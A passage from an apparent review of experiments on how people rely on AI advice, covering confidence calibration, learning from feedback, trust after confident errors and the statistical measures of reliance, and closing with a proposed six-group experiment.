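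Three groups of about 100 people used the same AI, which was calibrated by design. Each of its scores appeared with two piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer by the same number. The researchers controlled alignment by changing which cards people saw. One group saw a random sample, the second saw a sample biased away from the AI's score, and the third saw a sample biased towards it. A fourth group also saw cards biased towards the AI's score, but the researchers had adjusted the scores by multicalibration, using data from another 302 people.

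| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error | Measured calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's score | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's score | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards the AI's score, with adjusted scores | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Of the three groups that used the same AI, the least aligned group had the lowest calibration error, so poor calibration cannot explain a worse result in that group.

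The researchers counted how often people's final guess was the more common colour in the pile. When the first guess was the less common colour, people in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. When the first guess was already the more common colour, the two better-aligned groups kept it 1 or 2 points less often.

The groups in this comparison had the same AI but different information. Suppose the AI gives a 54% chance of red for a pile that is only 40% red. In the least aligned group, the sample contained too many red cards, so people tended to guess red, and the AI's estimate then supported their mistake. In the group with the opposite bias, people tended to see mostly black cards and guess correctly. The large difference may therefore come from people and the AI making the same mistakes, an overlap the joint-accuracy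 formula rules out.

The fourth group provides a cleaner test because its cards had the same bias as those in the least aligned group. Adjusting the scores improved final guesses by only about 2 points, whether or not the first guess was the more common colour. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess was the more common colour and weak when it was not. This comparison still changes more than alignment, because the adjusted scores also include information from the person's own confidence.

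The theory does not fully explain the results either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the best accuracy a rational user could have achieved in each group, and it was nearly the same across groups, although people's actual accuracy differed. The theoretical limit on the loss is too loose to explain this difference, since an alignment error of 0.20 allows a loss of up to 50 points.

One possible explanation is that alignment makes a good policy easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with perfect alignment, the best policy needs only one switch point for each level of the user's confidence. With four levels of confidence and 13 possible AI scores, a user has to learn four switch points instead of the best guess for each of 52 combinations.

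They measured the cost of learning as regret, the total loss compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Without alignment, regret over *T* decisions can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{HCT}$, where *H* is the number of levels of user confidence and *C* is the number of AI scores. With perfect alignment, their learning algorithm keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, which doesn't depend on the number of scores.

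Corvelo Benz and colleagues used data from the card game and the four earlier tasks to compare algorithms that learn switch points with one that learns each combination separately. The switch-point algorithms had lower regret in every case except the income-judging task, even though alignment was never perfect. They needed only a weaker condition, that for each level of the person's confidence, the outcome becomes more likely as the AI's score rises. Overconfidence that preserves the order of the scores meets this condition, and the algorithms would learn a higher switch point just as easily. But they store every past outcome and calculate the best switch point exactly, which a person can't do.

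## Does miscalibration still matter once users have seen outcomes or been warned?

An AI's overconfidence doesn't harm a fully informed user, who knows how often the AI is right at each confidence score. Real users have to learn this from outcomes or be told. The effects of accuracy and calibration therefore depend on whether an experimenter measures them before or after users have this information.

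Suppose two AIs both have a mean confidence of 80%, but one is 80% accurate and the other 60%. People who have seen no outcomes, and can't judge the answers for themselves, have no reason to treat the two differently, so accuracy seems to have no effect on reliance. After a few hundred outcomes, they may follow the first AI much more than the second. An experimenter could therefore conclude that only displayed confidence matters, or that only accuracy does, depending on whether they measured behaviour early or late. MacCoun and colleagues describe a similar change in how people judge witnesses. People assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence of how well it matches accuracy.

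### Can people learn without outcomes?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can learn an AI's accuracy without feedback. Students answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. On the first four, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given confidently. The table shows how often students gave up that answer.

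| Model's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The model's record made a large difference with feedback but no significant difference without it. The first row also shows a drawback of learning that an AI is accurate, since students who had seen four correct recommendations were more likely to accept a wrong one.

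An older experiment found that people can learn about an adviser without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people which of two boxes contained more dots. Four virtual advisers were 80% or 60% accurate, and each sounded sure half the time. Two were always right when they sounded sure, while the confidence of the other two was unrelated to whether they were right. The researchers call this a difference in calibration, but it is a difference in discrimination. Both accuracy and discrimination increased an adviser's influence, even among the 23 people who had no feedback on individual answers.

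These people could use their own answers as a substitute for feedback. If a person has accuracy *h*, an adviser has accuracy *a* and their errors are independent, then in a two-option task they agree with probability

$$ha + (1-h)(1-a)$$

Pescetelli and Yeung kept people's accuracy at about 70%, so people agreed with the better advisers 62% of the time and with the worse ones 54% of the time. Agreement is even more informative if people give it more weight when they are sure of their own answer. But Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had got half of them wrong. With *h* at 50%, the formula gives 50% agreement for any adviser, so students could learn nothing about the model from how often it agreed with them. They also had only four questions to learn from, whereas each of Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers gave about 100 recommendations.

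An experiment without feedback therefore does not completely remove the effect of accuracy. People who know something about the task can still notice a bad adviser, although judging the adviser by their own knowledge will mislead them if they and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes.

### How quickly do people learn what the scores mean?

With feedback, people can learn to correct for a large distortion in an AI's confidence scores within 50 recommendations. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers randomly assigned 200 people to four simulated AIs with different patterns of confidence scores. All four AIs were right half the time, and the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers was equally wide, but in the reversed pattern the wrong answers had the higher scores. Participants judged whether each recommendation was right and learned the outcome immediately.

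| Pattern | Share right at a score of 40% | At 60% | At 80% | Participants' success, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4% | 96% | Over 99% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Under 1% | 1% | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 96% | 4% | Under 1% | 42% | 69% |

The shares in the table follow from the simulation's settings, allowing for the rounding of the scores participants saw to the nearest 10%. Even the standard pattern is not calibrated, since a recommendation with a score of 60% is right about 96% of the time. In every pattern, the chance of being right changes between almost zero and almost 100% over a narrow range of scores. The patterns differ in where this change happens and, in the reversed case, in its direction.

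With overconfident scores, participants were 7 percentage points less accurate at the start than with the standard pattern, but no less accurate by the end. Underconfidence did not reduce accuracy at either stage. However, participants improved by 24 points even with the standard pattern, compared with 32 points with the overconfident pattern, so most of the improvement did not come from correcting a shift in the scores. With the standard pattern, accepting every recommendation scored above 50% and rejecting the rest would have been right about 97% of the time from the first trial, yet participants began at 62%. Perhaps they first relied on their own impression of the dots, which was useless because every colour had the same number.

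#### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers explain the results with two quantities that change as a person learns. Baseline trust *b* is the person's general tendency to believe the AI, and sensitivity *w* is how strongly they respond to its scores. When the AI gives a score *c*, the person thinks it is right with probability *v*, where

$$L(v) = b + w\,L(c)$$

and *L* again converts a probability into log-odds. The outcome then produces a prediction error *δ*, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and −*v* if it was wrong. The person updates both quantities:

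$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,\delta \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,L(c)$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ can differ between right and wrong recommendations.

For example, people in the overconfident group began with a *b* of 0.62 and a *w* of about 0.6, so a recommendation with a score of 80% seemed to them about 81% likely to be right. If it was wrong, the prediction error was −0.81. This group's learning rates for wrong recommendations were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, so *b* would fall to 0.25 and *w* to 0.54. The next recommendation with a score of 80% would then seem 73% likely to be right.

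The average values of *b* and *w* also give an approximate switch point, the score at which people thought the AI equally likely to be right or wrong. It began near 25% in every group because people trusted the AI from the start. By the last trial it was about 48% with the standard pattern (the best value was 50%), 66% with the overconfident one (best 75%) and 29% with the underconfident one (best 25%). Underconfidence may have been harmless at first because people started near the best switch point for it.

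Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the group that saw them, 44% of people were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Their final sensitivity to the scores was almost zero, so they had stopped following the scores but had not learned to use them in reverse. The successful learners had begun with similar expectations but changed their sensitivity far more after each error.

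#### Would people learn as fast with a real AI?

The distortions in this experiment were unusually easy to detect. When the overconfident AI gives five recommendations with a score of 60%, all five are almost always wrong, which would happen only 1% of the time with a calibrated AI. A milder distortion takes much longer to notice. If an AI has a mean confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70%, a person needs about 84 outcomes to estimate its accuracy with a standard error of 5 points, half the gap.

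Because every AI was 50% accurate, the experiment also can't show whether people learn about accuracy faster than about calibration.

### Why does trust recover slowly after confident errors?

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a few confident errors had effects that lasted to the end of the session. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgment and then learned the outcome. For some groups, after question 10, the AI gave one to nine wrong answers in a row with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal.

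| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
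| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

This result is easier to reconcile with the fast learning that Li and Steyvers found if we separate judgments from bets. After five errors, people largely relearned which answers to believe, and their judgments recovered to 90%, almost as good as in the group that saw no such errors. But their bets did not recover. If the size of a bet is unrelated to whether it wins, smaller bets account for more than four-fifths of the earnings these people lost after question 40.

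The AI in this experiment also changed its behaviour twice, while each AI in the dot task kept one pattern throughout. On the normal questions, every answer with a score above 55% was right. A participant who learned this rule would have lost money on the five errors, and could not have known afterwards that the errors had ended. Someone who weighted every outcome equally would have concluded by question 60 that answers with scores above 70% were right about 74% of the time. That is a reason for caution, but it does not justify smaller bets. Wins and losses were equal in size, so the maximum bet had the highest expected earnings whenever the chance of winning was above 50%.

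The recovery may also be slow because unsurprising outcomes often leave people's opinions unchanged. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, analysed data from 240 people who each saw 30 outcomes and estimated the AI's future accuracy after each one. In 67% of cases, the estimate did not change. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome differed more from what they had expected. For someone who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, an error is more surprising than a success, so trust could fall after a few errors and need many successes to recover. But people whose estimates did not change may still have learned something, because they may round their answers or ignore small changes of opinion.

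#### Was it the errors or the confidence?

Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the loss of trust to miscalibration, but the confident errors also made the AI less accurate. Five errors after ten normal questions reduced its expected accuracy over the first 15 questions from 70% to 47%. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the AI make five errors while expressing low confidence.

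One group saw five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. This raised the AI's expected accuracy over the first 15 questions to 80%, but people still earned less afterwards (4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for those who saw no misleading scores and 4.0 for those who saw five confident errors). Lower accuracy cannot explain that loss, so this group provides better evidence than the confident-error group that misleading scores do lasting harm. Participants could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a low bet shows doubt about their ability to interpret the AI more than doubt about its accuracy.

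The comparison group's AI was also miscalibrated. On the questions the researchers call calibrated, correct answers had confidence scores spread evenly from 45% to 85%, and wrong answers had scores from 20% to 55%. Mean confidence was about 57%, although 70% of answers were correct. The calibration error was about 0.27, because most confidence levels had only correct answers or only wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows how people react when confidence scores temporarily stop following a useful pattern, rather than when a calibrated AI becomes miscalibrated.

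The loss of trust also spread from one subject area to the other. When the confident errors were all on mathematics questions or all on trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. If an AI is badly calibrated on one kind of task, people may therefore use it less on tasks where it is well calibrated.

### Does a warning help?

Developers could tell users that an AI is miscalibrated instead of waiting for them to find out. A second experiment in the study that compared AIs with a mean confidence of 60%, 70% and 80% on city photographs tested this with 126 new participants. Before judging ten practice photographs, participants read that their AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an explanation and an example. They also learned the right answer after each practice photograph and the AI's accuracy at the end of practice. They then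 judged 30 photographs without feedback, as in the first experiment.

About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their decisions did not improve significantly.

| | Overconfident, no warning | Overconfident, warning | Underconfident, no warning | Underconfident, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 70% | 46% | 40% | 45% |
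| Answers corrected, out of 30 (estimate) | 5.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Answers spoiled, out of 30 (estimate) | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, the warning prevented about 1.8 spoiled answers per person, but also about 1.5 corrections. People followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The warned group whose AI's confidence matched its accuracy gained 12.5 points, significantly more than either of the other warned groups.

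The wording of the warning may have contributed to this overcorrection. Its example of overconfidence was an AI with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was only 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the scores would have treated the AI's mean confidence as 60%, the same as the underconfident AI's in the first experiment, where people switched 40% of the time, close to the 46% here.

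This does not explain the result for the underconfident AI, whose warning gave the example of an AI with 70% confidence and 90% accuracy. If people had added 20 points to its scores, they should have switched much more often, but switching hardly changed. In both miscalibrated groups, people trusted the AI's answers less than people with the matched AI did, although all three AIs were equally accurate and participants had seen the results of the practice photographs. They seem to have treated miscalibration as a general fault rather than an error they could correct by adjusting the scores up or down.

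A more precise warning might work better, such as telling people that recommendations with a score of about 80% are right about 70% of the time. The researchers could also have recalibrated the scores instead, so that users would not have to do any arithmetic.

### Can miscalibrated scores improve people's own judgment?

Users compare an AI's confidence with their own, so an AI that changes their self-confidence could affect their later decisions. In the blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one, then judged 100 more and saw a classifier's prediction after each judgment. Seeing underconfident probabilities from the classifier improved their calibration when they later judged cells without it.

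At the start, when these novices gave a cell a 90% chance of being cancerous, the real chance was about two in three. By the end, it was about 77%. Calibration hardly changed in the groups that saw recalibrated probabilities or only the classifications, even though they saw just as many outcomes and predictions.

The calibrated display did not help because the classifier was far more accurate than its novice users. Its recalibrated probabilities were mostly close to 0% or 100%, as they should be for a classifier that is right 94% of the time. The novices were right only about 70% of the time and already gave too many extreme answers. The underconfident display showed them a level of certainty closer to what their own ability justified.

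The best display for teaching may therefore be a poor one for making decisions with the AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues improved joint accuracy by exaggerating the confidence of good advice, which could make novices like these even more certain. The blood-cell experiment did not test that conflict directly, because participants never used the AI to revise a judgment. It also tested them in the same session, so the improvement may not last.

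## Which measures of reliance can be compared when accuracy differs?

Several common measures of reliance change with an AI's accuracy even when people treat its recommendations the same way. An experiment that varies accuracy can therefore seem to show that people's behaviour changed when it didn't.

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent of the AI's, and whenever they disagree with the AI, they toss a coin to decide whether to switch to its answer. The table shows what an experimenter would record if this person worked with two AIs of different accuracy.

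| Measure | 55% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate (final answers that match the AI's) | 75.5% | 78.5% |
| Switches, out of all cases | 24.5% | 21.5% |
| Switches, out of disagreements | 50% | 50% |
| Over-reliance, out of all wrong recommendations | 70% | 70% |
| Over-reliance, out of disagreements | 27.6% | 10.5% |
| Under-reliance, out of all correct recommendations | 20% | 20% |
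| Under-reliance, out of disagreements | 22.4% | 39.5% |
| Joint accuracy | 57.5% | 72.5% |

With the better AI, the agreement rate rises and the switch rate falls because the person disagrees with it less often (43% of cases against 49%), so more answers match from the start and fewer are left to switch. Dividing switches by disagreements instead of by all cases removes this effect.

Dividing the two reliance errors by the number of disagreements, however, makes them depend on the AI's accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* gives formulas of this kind in its review of 22 experiments. The person here tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the AI's advice. By these formulas, their over-reliance still falls by more than half with the more accurate AI, because there is less wrong advice to follow, and their under-reliance nearly doubles. A researcher might wrongly conclude that people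 are too sceptical of accurate AIs.

Over-reliance, measured as a share of all wrong recommendations, stays at 70% only because the AI's errors are independent of the person's. Of those 70 percentage points, 40 come from cases where the person already had the same wrong answer as the AI. If the better AI made its mistakes mainly on hard questions, where the person alone was right only 40% of the time, the rate would rise to 80%.

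People and AI often make errors on the same cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When one person was wrong and the AI was right, a second person working without the AI was right 71% of the time. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person was right 47% of the time. If the errors were independent, these figures would be about equal.

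Even the share of disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer can change with the AI's accuracy alone, if people have some ability to recognise good advice. Berger and colleagues found that people adopted 34% of the correct advice they had disagreed with and 20% of the wrong advice. At those rates, the person in the example would switch in 26% of disagreements with the worse AI and 31% with the better one, only because more of the better AI's advice is correct.

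The safest comparison therefore uses two switch rates, one for disagreements in which the AI is right and one for those in which it is wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a similar pair of measures, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to switch would average 50% on both measures with either AI. The measures could still differ between two real AIs if one makes errors that are easier to spot.

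Joint accuracy matters most to a developer, but it combines the quality of the advice with the person's use of it. For someone with accuracy *h* who switches in a share *s* of disagreements, regardless of whether the AI is right,

$$\text{joint accuracy} = h + s\,(a-h)$$

Here the 15-point rise in joint accuracy comes entirely from *a*.

Some measures of "appropriate reliance" have a similar weakness. They add together the correct advice people accept and the wrong advice they reject, so they improve when people follow an AI more regardless of whether its advice is correct, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice.

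### When the AI is rarely wrong

An accurate AI gives researchers few chances to observe over-reliance. In a session of 50 recommendations, an AI that is 90% accurate makes 5 errors and one that is 60% accurate makes 20. If the true over-reliance rate is 70% with both, the standard error of one participant's measured rate is about 20 percentage points with the first AI and 10 with the second. The group with the more accurate AI would need four times as many people for the same precision, assuming everyone has the same underlying rate.

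This imbalance can make confidence and accuracy appear to interact when they don't. Suppose higher confidence scores raise over-reliance by 7 points with both AIs, and each group has 40 people. The increase would be about 3 standard errors with the less accurate AI, which is clearly significant, but only 1.5 with the more accurate one. A researcher who tested the two separately might wrongly conclude that confidence matters only when the AI is inaccurate. To claim an interaction, they must test the difference between the two effects.

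Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two switch rates, but it also struggles with rare errors. Let *H* be the share of correct disagreeing advice that a person adopts and *F* the share of wrong disagreeing advice. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here *d′* measures how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice, and *c* (unrelated to the confidence score *c* in earlier formulas) measures their general reluctance to switch. The averages from Berger and colleagues, 34% and 20%, give a *d′* of 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63, so people could barely tell correct advice from wrong advice and were reluctant to switch. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends this approach because accuracy and agreement can hide a change in how much evidence people demand before they decide.

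If a participant never adopts wrong advice, *F* is zero and *d′* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to the number adopted and one case to the total. This correction has a larger effect when the AI makes fewer errors. A person who is right 60% of the time will disagree with about 3 of the more accurate AI's 5 errors and about 12 of the less accurate AI's 20. If they reject all of this wrong advice, the corrected *F* is 0.5/4, or 12.5%, with the more accurate AI and 0.5/13, or 3.8%, with the less accurate one. For the same *H*, their *d′* would be about 0.6 lower with the more accurate AI. Researchers can reduce this bias by pooling cases across participants before calculating *d′*, or by fitting one statistical model to everyone's answers.

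### How much people rely and how well

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates the quantity of reliance from its quality. Its framework covers yes-or-no decisions in which people see the AI's recommendation together with the question, so they give no initial answer to compare with their final one. Quantity, here called *A*, is the share of recommendations people follow, and quality depends on which ones they follow.

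Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person follows 7 of its recommendations. If those are the 7 correct ones, the person gets every case right. If the person follows all 3 wrong recommendations and rejects 3 correct ones, joint accuracy is only 40%. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad would average 58%. Quality is the person's position between the worst and best possible results, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unless people follow very little of the advice (*A* below 1 − *a*), the formula is

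$$Q = \frac{\text{joint accuracy} - (a + A - 1)}{2\,\min(1-a,\; 1-A)}$$

The framework shows how two changes to a system can have the same effect on the accuracy of people's decisions for different reasons. One change might help people reject the AI's incorrect recommendations, while the other only makes them follow more of its recommendations, which are usually correct.

Schoeffer and colleagues describe *Q* as independent of the AI's accuracy and use it to compare studies, but its formula includes that accuracy, *a*. The coin-tosser has a *Q* of 0.55 with the 55% accurate AI and 0.30 with the 85% accurate one. Much of this difference arises because the score for no discernment also changes. Over the same range of *A*, that score is 1 minus the smaller of *a* and *A*, which gives 0.45 with the first AI and about 0.21 with the second. The coin-tosser scores about 0.1 higher than this in both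 cases. They do so only because their own answers are better than guesses, so *Q* also reflects people's knowledge of the task.

This affects a comparison that Schoeffer and colleagues make between two earlier experiments. Quality was 0.29 in the first, where the AI was 67% accurate, and 0.53 in the second, where it was 57% accurate. The chance levels were about 0.33 and 0.43, so the difference between them accounts for roughly 0.10 of the 0.24 gap. Quality is still higher in the second experiment after subtracting that amount. The researchers also acknowledge that their diagrams are poorly suited to comparing AIs of different accuracy.

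The share of people who outperform their AI also can't be compared fairly when accuracy differs, because it falls as the AI gets more accurate even if people rely on it in the same way. Someone who follows 7 of 10 recommendations at random has a 33% chance of beating a 60% accurate AI, an 18% chance of beating a 70% accurate one and a 7% chance of beating an 80% accurate one.

### Comparing people with the best possible decisions

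*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's results with those of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. This decision-maker chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's, knowing how likely each is to be right. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which someone chooses the AI's answer. A person over-relies if their level is above the rational decision-maker's and under-relies if it is below.

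With nothing to distinguish one case from another, a rational decision-maker would never switch to the 55% accurate AI and would always switch to the 85% accurate one. By this standard, the coin-tosser over-relies on the first AI, losing 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, and under-relies on the second, losing 12.5. The measure changes with the AI's accuracy, as it should, because the same behaviour is a worse policy with the second AI.

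Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. This limit makes sense only for someone who can recognise the AI's errors. Someone who cannot does best by following every recommendation from a 70% accurate AI, but that would count as over-reliance under this definition.

Guo and colleagues also divide the loss into two parts. They calculate the best result achievable at the person's reliance level. The gap between that result and the rational result is the reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too rarely. The rest is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong cases.

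The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which a person who is right 65% of the time sees the AI's original, raised or swapped scores. The person's errors are independent of the AI's, and the best possible joint accuracy is 72.5% in every row.

| What the person does | Switches, out of disagreements | Joint accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes calibrated scores at face value (60% and 80%) | 47% | 72.5% | 0 | 0 |
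| Takes raised scores at face value (70% and 90%) | 100% | 70% | 2.5 points | 0 |
| Takes swapped scores at face value (80% and 60%) | 53% | 62.5% | 0.3 points | 9.7 points |
| Ignores the scores and tosses a coin | 50% | 67.5% | 0.2 points | 4.8 points |

The overall switch rate shows the harm from raised scores but barely shows the harm from swapped ones. The first row also shows why judging people by outcomes can be misleading. This person makes the best possible decisions but still adopts a third of the wrong advice they disagree with, because even the stronger recommendations are wrong 20% of the time.

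Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions and found that people followed the AI more than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected. This excess reliance reduced accuracy only slightly. Most of the lost accuracy came instead from following the AI on the wrong questions, so lowering people's general trust in it would not have helped much.

The method has practical limits. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of how much a rational decision-maker could improve on the person alone or the AI alone, whichever does better. No such improvement is possible for the coin-tosser, so the calculation divides by zero. Reporting losses in percentage points, as in the table, avoids this problem. Researchers must also estimate the best possible result from their data, and if every case is different, they can calculate only upper and lower bounds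 on it. A discrimination loss also does not show whether people misjudged the AI's chance of being right or their own.

### Why trust ratings and behaviour can differ

Trust is an attitude towards the whole system, while reliance is a choice about each recommendation. That choice also depends on how sure people are of their own answer, how much time they have and how serious a mistake would be.

People can also follow advice they distrust. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Without feedback, ratings still reflected the quality of the advice to some extent, but behaviour did not reflect it at all. An experimenter who measured only trust would have concluded that people had noticed the bad advice, and missed that they still followed it.

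*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on automation and found that the average correlation between people's trust and their dependence was quite low. Combining groups can also make the link look stronger than it is. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, the correlation between trust and agreement with the AI was 0.43 across all participants, but −0.35 within two of the groups and −0.17 (not significant) within a third. The positive overall correlation therefore probably came from differences between groups.

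### Measures for accuracy and for calibration

Calibration is easier to study than accuracy because two groups can see the same cases and recommendations with different confidence scores, so the AI is wrong equally often in both. Agreement rates, switch rates and joint accuracy are then comparable, and over-reliance can be estimated about equally precisely in each group. The main risk is averaging over scores, which hid the effect of swapped scores in the table. Researchers can avoid this by reporting switch rates at each level of the AI's actual accuracy, such as the weaker and stronger halves of the example.

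When accuracy varies, the two separate switch rates are the best evidence of a change in behaviour. Joint accuracy is also informative if researchers calculate what it would have been had behaviour stayed the same. If the person in the first example reached 80% with the better AI, 15 points of the 22.5-point improvement would come from better advice and 7.5 from using that advice better.

An experiment that varies both accuracy and confidence needs to measure both joint accuracy and switch rates. Suppose that, in that example, higher confidence raises switching from 50% to 70% of disagreements with both AIs. Joint accuracy would fall by 1 point with the 55% accurate AI and rise by 5 points with the 85% accurate one. Accuracy and confidence would interact, and the effect of confidence would even change direction, although people responded to the higher scores in the same way with both AIs.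 This interaction would show that the value of displayed confidence depends on the AI's accuracy, but not that people can tell justified confidence from unjustified confidence.

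## What would a decisive experiment have to show?

A decisive experiment would have to show what happens when a weak AI displays calibrated confidence scores and a strong AI displays miscalibrated ones. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that showing scores lowered joint accuracy with their weakest classifier, which was also the worst calibrated, and raised it with their strongest. They did not test the opposite combinations, where the accuracy and calibration explanations predict different results.

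### Six groups

The experiment has to vary the AI's accuracy, the calibration of its confidence scores and whether people see those scores. Two levels of each would normally give eight groups, but six are enough here because recalibration changes only the scores, so people who don't see them get the same advice before and after it.

Suppose people working alone are right 60% of the time in a task with 16 possible answers. The weak AI is 50% accurate and the strong one 70%. Each participant judges 40 cases, and the AI gives half of its recommendations a lower score and the other half a higher one.

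| | Weak AI (50% accurate) | Strong AI (70% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | Recommendation only | Recommendation only |
| Calibrated scores | 45% and 55% | 55% and 85% |
| Overconfident scores | 55% and 65% | 65% and 95% |

The overconfident scores are all 10 points too high. For the two groups that see the strong AI's scores, the AI's accuracy and mean confidence match those for two groups in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

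*W* and *S* are the average joint accuracy with the weak and strong AI. Subscripts mark whether the AI shows no scores (0), calibrated scores (*c*) or overconfident scores (*o*). The experiment can answer five questions.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| How much does accuracy matter when people see no scores? | $S_0 - W_0$ |
| Does overconfidence do harm with the weak AI? | $W_o - W_c$ |
| Does overconfidence do harm with the strong AI? | $S_o - S_c$ |
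| Does the effect of overconfidence depend on accuracy? | $(S_o - S_c) - (W_o - W_c)$ |
| Do calibrated scores help more with the strong AI? | $(S_c - S_0) - (W_c - W_0)$ |

The last comparison repeats the 2023 one with both AIs calibrated. If showing scores still hurts with the weak AI and helps with the strong one, miscalibration cannot explain the difference.

### What each explanation predicts

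The next table gives each explanation's predictions for the display effect on joint accuracy.

| Explanation | Weak, overconfident | Strong, calibrated | Weak, calibrated | Strong, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Harm | Benefit | No harm | Harm |
| Accuracy | Harm | Benefit | Harm | Benefit |
| Discrimination | Harm | Benefit | Harm | Benefit |
| Higher scores make people follow the AI more | Harm | Benefit | Less harm | More benefit |

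All four explanations predict the same results for the first two combinations, which resemble those in the 2023 experiment. The other two combinations distinguish the calibration explanation from the other three.

The explanation in the last row does not fit all of the 2023 results, because people switched less when they saw the strong classifier's scores. It still belongs in the table because Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerated confidence can improve decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues cite that experiment and one by Cao and colleagues as evidence that better-calibrated scores do not always make an AI more helpful. The tests should therefore be two-sided, so that they can detect either benefit or harm from overconfidence.

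Measuring the effect of overconfidence separately for each AI distinguishes the first two explanations. If calibration matters, overconfidence may do equal harm with both AIs, and if only accuracy matters, it does no harm with either. The interaction between accuracy and overconfidence is zero in both cases, so it does not separate them. The interaction instead tests the explanation in the last row, which predicts that overconfidence does harm with the weak AI and helps with the strong one.

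Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose the display effects are −6 points (weak and overconfident), −2 (weak and calibrated), +1 (strong and overconfident) and +6 (strong and calibrated). The first and last differ by 12 points, as in the earlier invented example with three classifiers. Recalibrating the weak AI first adds 4 points, and then replacing it with the calibrated strong AI adds 8. In the opposite order, the stronger AI adds 7 points and recalibration adds 5. Calibration therefore accounts for 4 or 5 of the 12 points, depending on the order, and the 1-point difference is the interaction.

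### Three more groups

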